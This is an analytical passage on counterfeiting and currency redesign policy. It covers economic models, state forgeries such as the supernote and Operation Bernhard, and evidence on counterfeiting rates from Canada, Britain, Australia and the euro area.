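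In the example, the cost of forging a given note falls year after year as printing equipment gets cheaper, but no fakes appear until it drops below $10 million. Counterfeiting then jumps from nothing to a full print run. A redesign trigger of 30 ppm or 100 ppm gives no warning of this jump, because the count stays at zero until it happens. The issuer would do better to track the cost of making a good fake. The US government did something like this in 2016, when it changed its plans because of a new technology rather than a rise in the number of fakes.

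In practice, most currencies have a steady trickle of fakes. Opportunists with home printers need to buy almost no equipment, so no sharp threshold applies to them as a group. A threshold is more plausible for professional operations with large print runs, such as the one in Windsor, Ontario, in 2001. An issuer may therefore need to count ordinary fakes and separately track the technology professionals use.

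### Whether issuers spend enough

The person holding a counterfeit note bears the loss, but the issuer decides how much to spend on preventing it. Critics can argue that issuers will therefore spend too little and redesign too late, just as a factory pollutes too much when other people breathe the smoke. In the formula, an issuer that ignores part of the public's losses sets *a* too low and chooses too long an interval between redesigns.

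One reply is that issuers have far more at stake than the value of the fakes. A central bank earns interest on the assets it holds against its notes and pays none to noteholders. The value of US currency in circulation grew by $73.6 billion in the year to May 2026. At an assumed interest rate of 4 percent, that growth is worth about $2.9 billion a year. The American public accepted $102 million in fakes in fiscal 2023. At the same rate, the government would lose about that much interest each year if fear of counterfeits reduced demand for US currency by $2.6 billion.

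This reply works only if counterfeiting makes people hold less cash, and at 14 counterfeits per million notes, most people never notice it. An issuer concerned about its income therefore has a strong reason to prevent a scare, such as the one that led shops in Ontario and Quebec to refuse large notes, but little reason to care about a grocer who loses $100.

Issuers also leave out what businesses pay to adapt their machines, which pushes them the other way, toward redesigning more often. The Bank of Canada estimated that businesses paid about five times as much to adapt their machines to polymer notes as the Bank paid to develop the notes. An issuer that counted only its own share would put the redesign cost K at one-sixth of its true value and redesign about 2.4 times (√6) as often as it should. If it also counted only one-sixth of the public's losses, the two errors would cancel and it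 would choose the right interval.

Nobody has measured these biases well enough to say which is larger. The American delays are weak evidence of underinvestment, because the government took longer between redesigns than it had planned. Its failure to keep a tested reserve is stronger evidence, because a reserve costs the issuer money immediately and mostly benefits other people later.

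## Old notes that stay valid after a redesign

Shops usually accept an old design for years after its replacement appears, so counterfeiters can keep copying it. After the United States issued a new $100 note in 1996, a commentary published by FEE, an American free-market foundation, pointed out that scanners and laser printers reproduced the old notes very well. The writer concluded that "there currently isn't any need to try" to forge the new note, however hard that was.

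Green and Weber, both economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, tested that objection with a mathematical model in *Will The New $100 Bill Decrease Counterfeiting?* (1996). They found that the policy could end counterfeiting even with the old notes still valid, but that it could also fail.

### Trading with three kinds of note

Each trader in the model makes one good and wants a different one. No two traders want each other's goods, so they need money. In every period, traders meet in random pairs. A seller who meets a suitable buyer can exchange a good for a note, and then must wait for a chance to spend it.

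The notes are genuine old ones, counterfeit old ones and new ones. Traders always recognize a new note, but they cannot tell whether an old note is genuine until they inspect it after accepting it. They can still try to spend it even if it is fake.

A share S of the population are government agents. When an agent meets someone holding a genuine old note, the agent swaps it for a new one. The agent confiscates a fake and gives nothing for it. The trader who lost the fake can then pay a cost, c, to make another, or drop out of trade for good. If V is the value of holding a fake (everything the holder can expect to buy from then on, discounted for the wait), the trader makes another only if

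V > c

Green and Weber start from an economy in which counterfeiters replace every fake they lose and the number of fakes stays constant until the new note arrives.

### How counterfeiting continues or ends

Eventually the agents will have replaced every genuine old note, and everyone will know that any old note still in use is fake. Counterfeiting can then persist only if sellers knowingly accept fakes. They might, because a seller who refuses has to wait for a buyer with a new note. In the model a seller accepts a known fake if

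(ρ + k) × k × u > (ρ + k + n) × S × c

Here u is the benefit of a purchase, k is the chance in each period of meeting someone who sells what the trader wants, n is the chance of meeting a buyer with a new note, and ρ is the interest rate, which measures impatience. Sellers are more willing to take a fake when new notes are scarce, because the wait for a buyer with one is longer, and when agents are few, because they will probably still have the fake when they get a chance to spend it. Counterfeiting can continue at its old level if this inequality and V > c both hold. It cannot if sellers would refuse a known fake, because counterfeiters would not pay to make notes they couldn't spend.

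Counterfeiting can also end at once. A seller wants an old note only if the next seller will take it, so if everyone expects others to refuse old notes, everyone refuses them. This can happen whatever the values of S and c. But people with genuine old notes cannot spend them either until they meet an agent.

In the third outcome, sellers keep accepting old notes but counterfeiters gradually stop making them. This requires V to fall below c once counterfeiters stop replacing fakes. V falls because confiscation shrinks the supply of money. Traders who have lost their fakes drop out, the rest take longer to find partners, and every note becomes less useful. The outcome also requires ρ × (ρ + k) > n × S, which keeps sellers willing to take an old note even if they know it is fake. In one simulation, counterfeiters replaced all their losses until period 426 and none afterward, though the periods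 have no fixed length in years. Green and Weber concluded from this delay that people shouldn't judge the new $100 a failure just because its first results were undramatic.

Confiscation and redesign support each other in this model. Without confiscation, sellers would always accept a known fake, so a new note might change nothing. Enough confiscation would stop counterfeiting even without a new note, but the new note reduces the amount of confiscation needed.

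How much a redesign reduces the enforcement needed depends on the numbers. Suppose that u is 1.5, k is 0.15 and ρ is 0.01, as in Green and Weber's simulation. Suppose also that a trader has a 10 percent chance of meeting a buyer with genuine money and a 2 percent chance of meeting one with a fake, and that a fake costs 7 to make. Without a new note, counterfeiters give up only if agents make up more than about 3.8 percent of the population. With a new note, the inequality becomes 0.036 > 1.82 × S, so counterfeiting cannot persist once agents exceed 2 percent, roughly half the share needed without one.

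### How far the assumptions hold

Assuming that traders always recognize new notes means assuming both that they can tell the new design from the old, which is usually easy, and that nobody can pass a fake of the new design, which is a much less safe assumption. In the German and Dutch experiment, even people looking for fakes missed about a fifth of them. Coin World's *Canada's use of polymer for notes thwarts forgers* (2016) reports that Canadian forgers have imitated the holograms on polymer notes with glittery wrapping paper, and have cut the clear windows out of real $5 notes and pasted them onto fake $50s and $100s.

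Britain's last paper notes stopped being legal tender after September 2022, yet the Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes* reports that about 200,000 fakes were taken out of circulation in 2025. The Bank does not divide that total by design, but most of the fakes must have been copies of polymer notes, since shops had little reason to accept paper ones. Green and Weber's assumption therefore describes a new note's first years better than its tenth year.

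They also assumed that traders cannot judge old notes at all. They thought this was accurate for places like Russia and the Middle East, where very good fake dollars were circulating and many banks did not know how to detect them. The assumption is too pessimistic for low-denomination American notes, because most fakes of them are crude.

The explanation for the gradual ending is the weakest part of the model, because it depends on confiscated fakes leaving traders short of money. In the example above, where agents are 1 percent of the population and a fake costs 9 to make, each fake is worth 9.28 while counterfeiters replace their losses and 8.96 after the fakes have disappeared. The difference is just enough to change whether counterfeiters make fakes, and it requires one note in six to be fake. If one note in 10,000 were fake, the police could confiscate every fake without making it harder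 for anyone to trade.

A more realistic reason for a gradual ending is that fakes make up a growing share of the old notes that remain. Suppose there are 25 fakes among a million old-design notes. Once the issuer has replaced 98.5 percent of the genuine notes, about 15,000 are left. If counterfeiters have kept the number of fakes at 25, one old note in 600 is now fake, which is roughly the rate at which a six-second check of a $20 note would pay for itself. Cashiers may become suspicious well before then because an old note looks unusual.

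But unfamiliarity can also help a counterfeiter, because a cashier who has not seen the old design for years may not remember what a real note looks like.

### Which design counterfeiters copy

Australia has the best figures. In 2020 it finished replacing its first polymer series, from the 1990s, with a more secure one. *Recent Trends in Banknote Counterfeiting* (Mann and Roche 2022), a Reserve Bank of Australia article, reports that only about 50 fakes of the new series had been found, all of low quality. In 2021 alone, the Bank received around 17,000 fakes in total.

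A gap like this can be misleading if most genuine notes are still old, since counterfeiters then have more reason to copy them. The Australian $50 largely avoids this problem because new and old notes were circulating in almost equal numbers. Counterfeiters still copied the old ones almost exclusively.

Counterfeiting of the $100 suggests that some counterfeiters also look for denominations in which old notes are common. Only 10 percent of $100s were of the new design, and in 2020 the $100 overtook the $50 as the most counterfeited Australian note. But Mann and Roche think that a single suspected counterfeiter, who specialized in the old $100, drove the shift. If they are right, the shift is weak evidence of how counterfeiters in general choose a target.

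Mann and Roche also tested whether copies of old notes become harder to pass as new notes spread. They compared monthly counts of fakes for each denomination from 2016 onward, adjusting for the amount of cash businesses deposited, lasting differences between denominations, and anything that affected all denominations in a given year. For the $50 and $100, each rise of 10 percentage points in the new design's share was associated with 70 fewer fakes a month, about 5 percent of recent detections. They found no significant effect for smaller notes. The yearly adjustment accounts for police work only if that work affects every denomination equally, so a raid on someone who forged only $50s could look like an effect of the new $50.

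British figures show that counterfeiters kept copying an old design almost until it stopped being valid. The Bank of England's *Instances of counterfeits of the new polymer £5 and £10 banknotes* (2019) gives monthly counts of counterfeits for the period when the paper and polymer versions were both valid.

| Note | Fakes of the paper note while both were valid | Fakes of the polymer note from launch to June 2019 |
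|---|---|---|
| £5 | 918 in nine months | 46 in 33 months |
| £10 | 11,039 in six months | 63 in 21 months |

The number of fake paper £10 notes fell from 2,546 in September 2017 to 996 in February 2018, the note's last month as legal tender. This fits the idea that fakes became harder to pass as genuine paper notes disappeared, although the Bank of England gave no count of the paper notes still in circulation each month.

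In Germany the old design also remained the main target. Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeit coins and banknotes* reports that fakes of the €20 almost halved after a new version appeared, while the €50, which still had its first design, made up over 60 percent of fakes in 2016. More than a year after the new €50 came out in April 2017, the €50's share had risen to 72 percent, and over four-fifths of the fake €50s copied the first design, according to Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeits in circulation*. The share rose even though the number of fake €50s fell, from about 25,000 per half-year in 2016 to 22,504 in the first half of 2018, because other fakes fell faster.

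The Canadian evidence is less exact. Police there received 1,500 fakes in December 2015, and Coin World reports that many copied the older paper notes, even though about 80 percent of the notes in circulation were polymer. Central Banking's *Counterfeiting rate ‘extremely low’ for Canadian polymer notes* reports a counterfeiting rate of 0.56 parts per million for the polymer series when polymer notes made up 75 percent of circulation.

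The figures from these countries mostly show that counterfeiters stuck with a design they already knew how to copy. That is enough to confirm the puzzle Green and Weber started from, because the old notes remained the weak point as long as people accepted them.

### Keeping old notes valid or canceling them

An issuer can remove that weak point by canceling the old notes. Some issuers no longer let people spend them in shops but will exchange them forever, while Denmark has made its old notes worthless.

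| Old notes | Replacement issued | No longer legal tender after | What holders can do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, all designs since 1914 | Various dates | Never | Spend them |
| Euro, first series | 2013–2019 (no new €500) | No date set | Spend them |
| British paper £5 | September 2016 | May 2017 | Exchange them, no deadline |
| British paper £10 | September 2017 | February 2018 | Exchange them, no deadline |
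| British paper £20 | February 2020 | September 2022 | Exchange them, no deadline |
| British paper £50 | June 2021 | September 2022 | Exchange them, no deadline |
| Swiss eighth series | From 2016 | April 2021 | Exchange them, no deadline |
| Danish series from before 2009 | 2009 series | May 2025 | Nothing, apart from exceptional cases |
| Danish 1000-krone, 2009 series | None | May 2025 | Nothing, apart from exceptional cases |

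The United States has never recalled or devalued a note, probably mainly because so many are held abroad. Green and Weber cite an estimate that 50 to 70 percent of US currency was outside the country. At the start of 1996, old-style $100 bills made up more than a quarter of the value of all cash in Russia. Green and Weber warned that suddenly canceling them would have shrunk Russia's money supply more severely than the US money supply shrank at the start of the Depression.

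The American promise does not fully protect those holders. The U.S. Currency Education Program's *Acceptance and Use of Older-Design Federal Reserve Notes* acknowledges that some countries may apply different exchange rates or acceptance policies to old designs, and leaves this to the market. A money changer abroad can therefore pay less than $100 for an old $100 note that is still valid in the United States.

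The euro area has similarly promised that first-series notes will always keep their value. They remain legal tender, though the ECB now produces only the second series. According to the ECB's *Europa series of euro banknotes*, even the €500 note, which the ECB has stopped producing, is still valid.

Britain withdrew its old notes much faster. The Bank of England wanted notes that were harder to counterfeit and lasted longer, and it gave people between five and 31 months to spend each paper note after its replacement appeared. By September 30, 2022, when the paper £20 stopped being legal tender, 1,601 million had come back and 242 million were still out (Bank of England, 2022). About 87 percent had returned in the two years and seven months since the new £20 appeared. Another 92 million came back over the next three and a half years. In March 2026 people still held 356 million paper notes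 of all four denominations, worth £6.1 billion (Bank of England, 2026).

The amount of notice also matters. In April 2021, the Swiss National Bank gave two days' notice that its eighth series of banknotes would stop being legal tender. Le News' *Short expiry notice for Swiss banknotes sparks criticism* (2021) describes people queuing outside banks, although a change in the law the year before had given them unlimited time to exchange the notes.

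Denmark gave 18 months' notice that its old notes would stop being valid, and wrote to everyone over 15. It withdrew them partly because shop staff might not recognize them, and because cash machines and retailers' closed cash systems could not take notes from before 1997, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *Questions regarding scope and background*. The 1000-krone note from the current series was also withdrawn, because people rarely needed it, criminals favored it and counterfeiters increasingly tried to copy it. From now on, Denmark will have only one valid series at a time.

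Danmarks Nationalbank's *The future of Danish cash* reports that by the May 2025 deadline, Danes had handed in 93 percent of the 1000-krone notes by value but only 26 percent of the older series. The central bank had expected the low return of older notes because many were lost or in collections. The missing notes hardly affect protection against counterfeits, since a shop that knows the old series is invalid will refuse a fake 1972 note whether or not the real ones are returned.

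An issuer can exchange old notes indefinitely with little loss of security, because a counterfeiter who can no longer spend an old-style fake in a shop has to take it to a bank or a central bank counter, where the staff are much better at detecting it. When Denmark later made its old notes worthless, it therefore gained little protection against counterfeiting beyond what it had already gained by ending their use in shops.

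Canceling old notes doesn't guarantee less counterfeiting than keeping them. Britain, where only polymer notes were valid, had about 41 fakes per million genuine notes in 2025. The euro area, where the 2002 designs were still legal tender, had 14 per million by the ECB's count. They differ in too many other ways for this to show that cancellation failed. Once old notes are canceled, though, counterfeiters who continue have to copy the new ones.

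## Supernotes and other forgeries made by states

Few counterfeiters can copy a newly designed note well, but the makers of the supernote did. In December 1989 a cash handler in the Philippines grew suspicious of a US note because of how its paper felt. It was the first supernote detected, according to a Secret Service spokesman interviewed for Route Fifty's *Secret Service stays on the trail of funny money* (2006). By 2006 the Secret Service's investigation had involved more than 130 countries and led to more than 170 arrests, but people still disagreed about who was printing the notes.

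### How good the notes were

Michael Merritt described the supernote to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the Secret Service (*Statement of Michael Merritt*, 2006). Its makers used intaglio and typographic printing (which uses raised type), as the Bureau of Engraving and Printing does. They reverse-engineered the paper and reproduced its red and blue fibers, security thread and watermark. They forged $50 notes as well as $100s, and newer versions corrected the flaws that banks and police had used to spot older ones.

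The Swiss federal criminal police knew of 19 versions of the supernote, according to *Swiss authorities question U.S. counterfeiting charges against North Korea* (Hall, 2007), a newspaper article that reprints part of their report. The fakes had tiny extra marks visible only through a magnifying glass. Under ultraviolet or infrared light, stripes appeared or the serial numbers vanished.

Quercioli and Smith wrote that supernotes were printed on bleached $1 notes and that banks could not detect them. The claim about bleached notes is almost certainly wrong. A bleached $1 has no watermark or thread, so it could not have been the paper Merritt described. Bleached notes might have been used for the earliest supernotes, since the genuine $100 had neither feature before the Series 1990 notes. But the US Treasury Department reported that the makers used specially manufactured paper, and the first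 supernote was detected because of its paper.

The second statement is partly true. Merritt testified that supernotes often escaped detection until they reached the Federal Reserve, but he also said that people could learn to spot them with minimal training and that some commercial machines caught them. The Treasury's teams visited banks and money exchanges abroad and found that clerks could identify even the best fakes by hand. So banks could detect supernotes, but many lacked the training or the right machines. In Peru, armored-transport companies checked dollars for the banks, and supernotes spread there for about three months in 2005.

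### Copies of the 1996 design

GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, warned in *Counterfeit U.S. Currency Abroad* (February 1996) that outdated security features and heavy use abroad exposed the dollar to counterfeiters. The redesigned $100 bill appeared a month later. Treasury figures show how long the makers of the supernote took to catch up.

| Fiscal year | Old-design supernotes passed ($ million) | 1996-design supernotes passed ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
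|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| 1999 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| 2000 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 2001 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 2002 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 2003 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 2004 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2005 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

Copies of the new design first reached the public in measurable amounts in fiscal 2000, about four years after its introduction, and overtook copies of the old design in 2003. During those years the total for both designs fell by almost two-thirds from its 1998 peak, so the redesign may have reduced the makers' business even though it didn't stop them. Arrests could also explain part of the fall.

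Most of the jump in 2005 came from Peru, where people accepted $2.8 million in fake dollars of all kinds. Even without that money, the world total for supernotes would have been at least $2.5 million, nearly double the 2004 figure.

The Treasury's figure of $22 million in supernotes passed covers only fiscal years 1996 to 2005, although its text gives the figure as the total for a sixteen-year investigation. The figure leaves out notes passed between 1989 and 1995. The other official total, about $50 million seized, covers the whole investigation.

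### The case against North Korea

The Treasury's 2006 report blames the North Korean government for producing and distributing the notes. It cites investigative and forensic analysis but does not describe it, and the public evidence is mainly about distribution. Merritt testified that police in Europe and Asia repeatedly caught North Korean officials passing large quantities of supernotes in the 1990s, and that diplomatic status protected the officials from prosecution. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report, *North Korean Counterfeiting of U.S. Currency*, cites two undercover operations against Chinese criminal gangs that reportedly netted $4 million in supernotes believed to be North Korean.

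In May 2005 a US grand jury indicted Sean Garland, an Irish political leader accused of moving more than $1 million in supernotes. The indictment, quoted in *North Korean Criminality Examined*, alleges that supernotes were manufactured in North Korea under its government's auspices. In 2009 the United States was still seeking Garland's extradition, so no American trial jury had heard the evidence.

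South Korean intelligence supported part of the accusation. It reported in 1998 that North Korea was forging $15 million in $100 notes a year, but told legislators in 2006 that it had no evidence of production after 1998. US officials reportedly traced $140,000 in fake notes, seized in South Korea in 2005, to a batch North Korea made in 2001.

### The Swiss doubts

In a report published in May 2007, the Swiss police agreed that only a government or a government-run organization could have made the notes, but seriously doubted that North Korea had. The country's banknote presses dated from the 1970s, and its own currency was so badly printed that they questioned whether it could produce supernotes. They also thought the quantity made no sense, because a press like North Korea's could print $50 million in a few hours, as much as the authorities had seized in sixteen years. The Secret Service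 stood by its accusation but would not share its evidence with the Swiss.

The argument about the presses is weaker than it looks. The Korea Policy Institute, which is skeptical of the American case, reports that North Korea bought an intaglio press from the Swiss firm Giori in the mid-1970s. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing also uses Giori presses, so North Korea had the right kind of machine. A government may print its own money badly because it spends little on printing. The paper and inks would have been harder to get, since American suppliers make them under exclusive contracts.

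Hall (2008), in *U.S. counterfeiting charges against N. Korea based on shaky evidence*, found other weaknesses in the American case. Many press reports relied on North Korean defectors. One of them described himself as a chemist, but a former roommate called him a liar who didn't know whose face was on the $100 note. INTERPOL (2006) brought together more than 60 people from police forces and the printing industry to discuss the supernote, but according to Hall the Secret Service gave them no details of its evidence. John Bolton, a former official known for his hard line on North Korea, told Hall that he had never seen hard evidence that its government made the notes, though he thought the evidence of distribution was damning enough.

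The rival theories have even less evidence behind them. US officials had mentioned Iran, Syria and East Germany as possible sources before they accused North Korea. The banknote writer Klaus Bender argued that only an American agency such as the CIA could have made notes this good and updated them so often, but this was a guess based on their quality.

The public evidence that North Koreans distributed supernotes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they printed them. The Congressional Research Service adds that a closed authoritarian state would probably control any such printing within its borders. That is a good argument against blaming private North Korean criminals, but it does not rule out a foreign supplier.

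### What happened to the supernote later

In June 2007, when the United States let North Korea recover money frozen in a Macao bank, the North Korean government promised to punish counterfeiters and destroy their equipment. It had always denied state involvement. Supernotes kept turning up, including in a large seizure in the South Korean port of Pusan, but in 2009 the US State Department could not tell whether the notes were new or came from old stock. Analysts later told VICE News they thought North Korea had greatly reduced or stopped its counterfeiting.

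Even if they were right, the redesigned $100 of 2013 may not be the reason. The Treasury's yearly figures for supernotes end with its 2006 report, the last of a series that Congress had ordered, so they can't show whether the number of supernotes passed fell before or after the new note appeared. The moving-image strip should be harder to reproduce than anything on the 1996 note. But the 1996 note was also a large improvement, and the supernote makers copied it within about four years.

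### Operation Bernhard

The best-known earlier forgery by a state was Nazi Germany's, and nobody disputes its origin. During the Second World War, Germany forced prisoners in the Sachsenhausen concentration camp to counterfeit Bank of England notes. Encyclopedia of Money's *Operation Bernhard* (2011) says 300 prisoners worked on the project, made as many as 400,000 notes a month for a time, and produced about £130 million in all. According to History News Network's *Hitler's 'forged fivers' mayhem*, a captured German agent told the British that the original plan was to scatter notes from the air to cause confusion.

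The German forgers were copying an old design. According to the Bank of England's history of its notes, the same picture of Britannia appeared on every note it issued from 1855 to 1956. The forgers copied the plates and paper but could not work out the numbering system, so they reused the serial numbers of genuine notes.

That gave the Bank a way to catch them. When a genuine note came back, a clerk recorded its number in a ledger as paid, and the Bank never reissued the note. The Bank of England's *Operation Bernhard* describes a clerk noticing in 1943 that a note from a British bank in Morocco had already been paid, so it had to be a forgery. Tiley's *The Third Reich's Bank of England* dates the first discovery to September 24, 1942, when a bundle of forged £10 notes arrived from the British Bank of West Africa. The two accounts may describe different batches.

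The ledger worked however good the printing was, except when a forgery arrived before the genuine note with the same number. The clerk would then have paid the forgery and later suspected the genuine note.

Tiley's claim that up to a third of all British notes in existence by 1945 were counterfeit is hard to reconcile with the amounts of money involved. The Bank's authorized issue had reached £1,350 million by the end of the war, so £130 million in forgeries would have been about 9 percent of the combined total by value, even if every forged note had survived. The share by number must have been lower, because the Germans forged £5 notes and above, while much of the genuine money was in £1 and 10-shilling notes. A third is more plausible for the higher denominations alone.

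Many of the forgeries never circulated. The Bank says most of them are thought to have ended up in Lake Toplitz in Austria, but The National Archives' *Bombing bank notes* says the Germans burned most of them and dumped the rest there. The second account fits better with what was recovered from the lake. In 1959 newspapers first suggested that the lake held about £700 million in notes, but later reported that the recovered notes had a face value of only £9 million.

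Britain first responded in 1943, when the Bank withdrew every denomination above £5. It changed the paper of the £5 in 1944, according to *Encyclopedia of Money*. A completely new £5, printed in blue, did not appear until February 21, 1957, according to Eden Camp's *Operation Bernhard*. The £10 returned in 1964, the £20 in 1970 and the £50 in 1981, all in designs that were much harder to forge. Britons therefore had no £10 note for about 21 years and no £50 for about 38.

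### Why a more expensive note may not stop a state

A redesign deters counterfeiters who want a profit by making good copies cost more than they earn. Quercioli and Smith's counterfeiter weighs the takings from fakes that pass, n × D × (1 − v), against the production cost c(q) and the expected punishment L. A state may also gain something besides money, such as damage to an enemy. If B is the value it puts on that gain, forging is worthwhile when

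n × D × (1 − v) + B > c(q) + L

A state can differ from a criminal gang in three of these terms. It may already have intaglio presses for printing its own currency, which makes c(q) smaller. Its diplomats can avoid prosecution, which makes L smaller. B may also be large.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a print run brings in $10 million, presses cost $8 million, materials cost $1 million, and there is no risk of punishment. A gang that has to buy the presses makes $1 million. If a redesign adds $3 million to the cost of materials and engraving, the gang would lose $2 million, so it would stop. A state that already owns the presses would pay $4 million and still make $6 million. If better checking also cut its revenue to $3 million, the state would lose $1 million, but it would continue as long as it valued the political effect at more than that.

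The difference is one of degree, because a redesign can also require something that is hard to buy. If the only supplier of a lens strip refuses to sell it, a state has to invent its own, which may take years or fail. The delay after 1996 suggests that even the makers of the supernote needed time to catch up. But meanwhile they could keep passing copies of the old design, the weakness that Green and Weber's model was built to study.

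### Defenses that do not rely on the cost of copying

Issuers can also reduce a forger's gains by inspecting notes centrally, which catches more fakes and shows where they come from. In March 2005 the Federal Reserve's cash office in Miami found large numbers of supernotes in deposits from Peru. The Secret Service then sent specialists there to train banks and transport companies. It also trained about 7,800 bank employees and police officers in 23 countries in the year before Merritt testified.

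Police can pursue the couriers who carry forged notes even when the printer is out of reach, because a courier without a diplomatic passport can go to prison. Supply controls can make the notes harder to produce. In 2005 Interpol asked its members to stop sales of banknote paper, ink and equipment to North Korea, but the makers had already copied the 1996 design, so the request could only hinder later versions.

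Limiting denominations reduces what a forger can earn from each fake. After Britain withdrew its larger notes, a forger had to pass ten £5 notes to make as much as from one £50 note. The United States could hardly have done the same, because at the end of 2005, $100 notes made up 72 percent of the value of its currency, and foreigners held almost two-thirds of them.

Sanctions let the issuer's government punish a state that its courts can't reach. In September 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macao, as a money-laundering concern, partly for allegedly helping North Korea circulate fake dollars. The Macao authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts, and banks in other countries cut ties with North Korean customers. The Congressional Research Service found that this hurt North Korea's leaders and obstructed some of the country's legitimate trade.

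The evidence against the bank was thin. Hall reports that an audit by Ernst & Young found only one case of counterfeit notes there, from 1994, and that those notes did not come from North Korea. *Financial Sanctions & North Korea*, a skeptical review of the official record, concludes that the Treasury acted on what the bank might do in the future. The officials responsible for the currency also did not control the sanctions. North Korea boycotted talks on its nuclear weapons because of the frozen money, and the United States agreed to release it so that the talks could continue.

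### Whether small volumes kept the harm low

By volume, the supernote was a minor problem. In fiscal 2005, the worst year on record, the public accepted $5.3 million in supernotes worldwide, about $1 for every $100,000 in genuine $100 notes. Over the whole investigation, the Secret Service seized more than seven times as much Colombian counterfeit money as supernotes. Merritt told the Senate that supernotes were unlikely to damage the US economy.

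Official totals may be too low, however. GAO warned that they included only fakes reported to the Secret Service and might miss high-quality ones because those are hard to detect. Estimates of North Korea's income from supernotes suggest a much larger trade. The Congressional Research Service reports income of $15 million to $25 million a year, and supernotes were selling for $60 to $70 each on the Chinese border in 2006. At $65 each, earning $15 million would mean selling notes with a face value of about $23 million a year, while the authorities recorded only about $5 million a year in passed and seized supernotes combined.

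Fakes that foreign banks found but never reported could explain some of the gap. But the income estimates are very uncertain, and VICE News found figures from $1.25 million to $250 million a year. The low official totals also fit the Treasury's finding that dollars abroad pass through banks and exchange houses often enough for large numbers of fakes to be detected.

Even a small number of counterfeits can do serious local harm. After small caches of supernotes turned up in Taiwan in 2004 and in Peru in 2005, many banks and shops there refused all $100 notes. People holding genuine $100 notes then had trouble spending them, and counts of counterfeits don't include that harm.

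How reassuring the small volume is depends on the reason for it. The Swiss police thought the makers could easily have circulated ten times as many notes without raising suspicion. If so, the dollar was safe partly because the makers held back, and they could have changed their minds. It is also doubtful that they were after profit, since Hall reports that $50 million in supernotes was worth less than the machinery needed to make them. CBS News' *Supernotes* suggested that a maker who didn't care about losing money sounded rather like North Korea's leader. But the $50 million counts only seized notes, and a state that already had a press would not have needed to buy all the machinery.

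The Treasury's explanation is that large quantities are hard to pass, because the same bank or person seldom accepts a batch of fakes twice. Events in Peru support this. Less than $3 million in fakes alarmed the banking system and brought in the Secret Service, so ten times as much would probably have closed that market sooner. A forger who wants dollars to spend has good reason to avoid such a scare, but that reason disappears if the aim is to make people distrust the currency, as in the German plan to drop pounds from the air.

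## Whether redesigns reduced counterfeiting

Most counterfeiters want money, so a redesign that makes good copies unprofitable should reduce the number of fakes. Counterfeiting rates have fallen since the early 2000s in Canada, the United States and the euro area. All three issued more secure notes during that time, but policing, bank machines and the use of cash also changed. Canada offers the best evidence because its rate rose and fell much further than the others' and it has replaced its notes often.

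### Canada's color notes

Between 1969 and 1979 Canada replaced its 1954 notes with a multicolored series. *The Canadian Journey*, a Bank of Canada history of its notes by Moxley, Meubus and Brown, says that offset presses could not easily reproduce the range of tints beneath each note's main color. In 1973 counterfeiting of the old $50 exceeded 950 parts per million. Quercioli and Smith calculated how far the rate of passed counterfeits for each denomination fell from its peak.

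| Note | Color design issued | Peak year | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | June 1970 | 1970 | 99% |
| $10 | November 1971 | 1971 | 99% |
| $5 | December 1972 | 1973 | 99% |
| $50 | May 1975 | 1975 | 98% |
| $100 | May 1976 | 1976 | 93% |

Counterfeiting of each of the five denominations peaked in the year of its new design or the year after, and the $50 peaked five years later than the $20. If a police campaign or a change in the law had ended the counterfeiting, all five should have peaked at about the same time. The spread of dates therefore makes these figures more persuasive than a single national total.

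The drop in counterfeiting may still overstate the effect of the redesigns. Any rate is lower after its worst year, and the Bank may have hurried to replace whichever note was in most trouble. Counterfeiters may also have moved from the new $20 to the old $50, which would raise the later peaks. Some moved to another currency. RCMP's *Counterfeit Currency in Canada* (2007) describes the country as a hub for forging US dollars in the 1970s and 1980s, because American notes had a single color and were much easier to copy. The new designs protected Canadians partly by shifting the harm to people who used US dollars.

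### The surge after 1990

Quercioli and Smith call the effect of the color notes temporary, though the counterfeiting rate was still only about 4 ppm in 1990. By then color copiers were spreading. The Bank had prepared for them with a foil patch that shifted from gold to green and had taken 16 years to develop. It put the patch on the $50 in December 1989 and later on the other notes of $20 and above. The patch worked for most of the 1990s, until counterfeiters learned to imitate it.

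| Year | Fakes passed | Rate (ppm) | New designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 21,200 | about 23 | |
| 2004 | 552,700 | 470 | $20, $50 and $100 with metallic stripe |
| 2005 | 402,568 | 326 | $10 with stripe |
| 2006 | 287,088 | 221 | $5 with stripe |
| 2010 | 53,536 | about 35 | |
| 2014 | 62,418 | 36 | All denominations on polymer by end of 2013 |
| 2015 | 16,445 | about 9 | |
| 2024 | 22,478 | 9 | |
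| 2025 | 42,204 | 14 to 17 | |

The rates for 1992, 2015 and 2025 are calculated from the counts. Some accounts give a higher 2004 count of more than 648,000 fakes passed, but the RCMP's *Currency counterfeiting continues to rise* (2005) shows that this total includes seized notes.

Cheap printers were only part of the reason for the surge. *The prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada*, a model court affidavit from the Bank of Canada, notes that few other countries came close to Canada's counterfeiting rate between 2004 and 2006, although people everywhere could buy the same equipment.

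One of Canada's redesigns made counterfeiting worse. In the 1990s the federal government was cutting costs, and the Bank of Canada thought debit cards might soon reduce the demand for cash, so it decided to buy security features from suppliers instead of developing them. It planned to print on a new material, plastic laminated between sheets of paper, but the owner of the technology withdrew its offer in December 1999. The Bank issued the new $10 in January 2001 on ordinary cotton paper, with three shiny maple leaves improvised to replace the image that the plastic layer would have carried.

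A new design is not enough by itself to reduce counterfeiting. Counterfeiters quickly learned to copy Canada's redesigned $10 note, and in 2004 its counterfeiting rate reached 1,292 per million notes, more than twice the $20's peak of 601. In *Paying with Polymer*, a Bank of Canada article, Spencer (2011) conceded that the Bank had not invested enough in advanced features.

### Why the Canadian rate fell after 2004

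Canada's counterfeiting rate had already fallen by more than 90 percent from its peak when the Bank of Canada issued its first polymer note in November 2011, though people often credit polymer for the low rate. The Bank's *Backgrounder on Canada’s new polymer bank note series* (2011) put the rate below 50 ppm. Carney (2013), then the Bank's governor, acknowledged at the launch of the last two polymer notes that there had been considerable progress before the series appeared.

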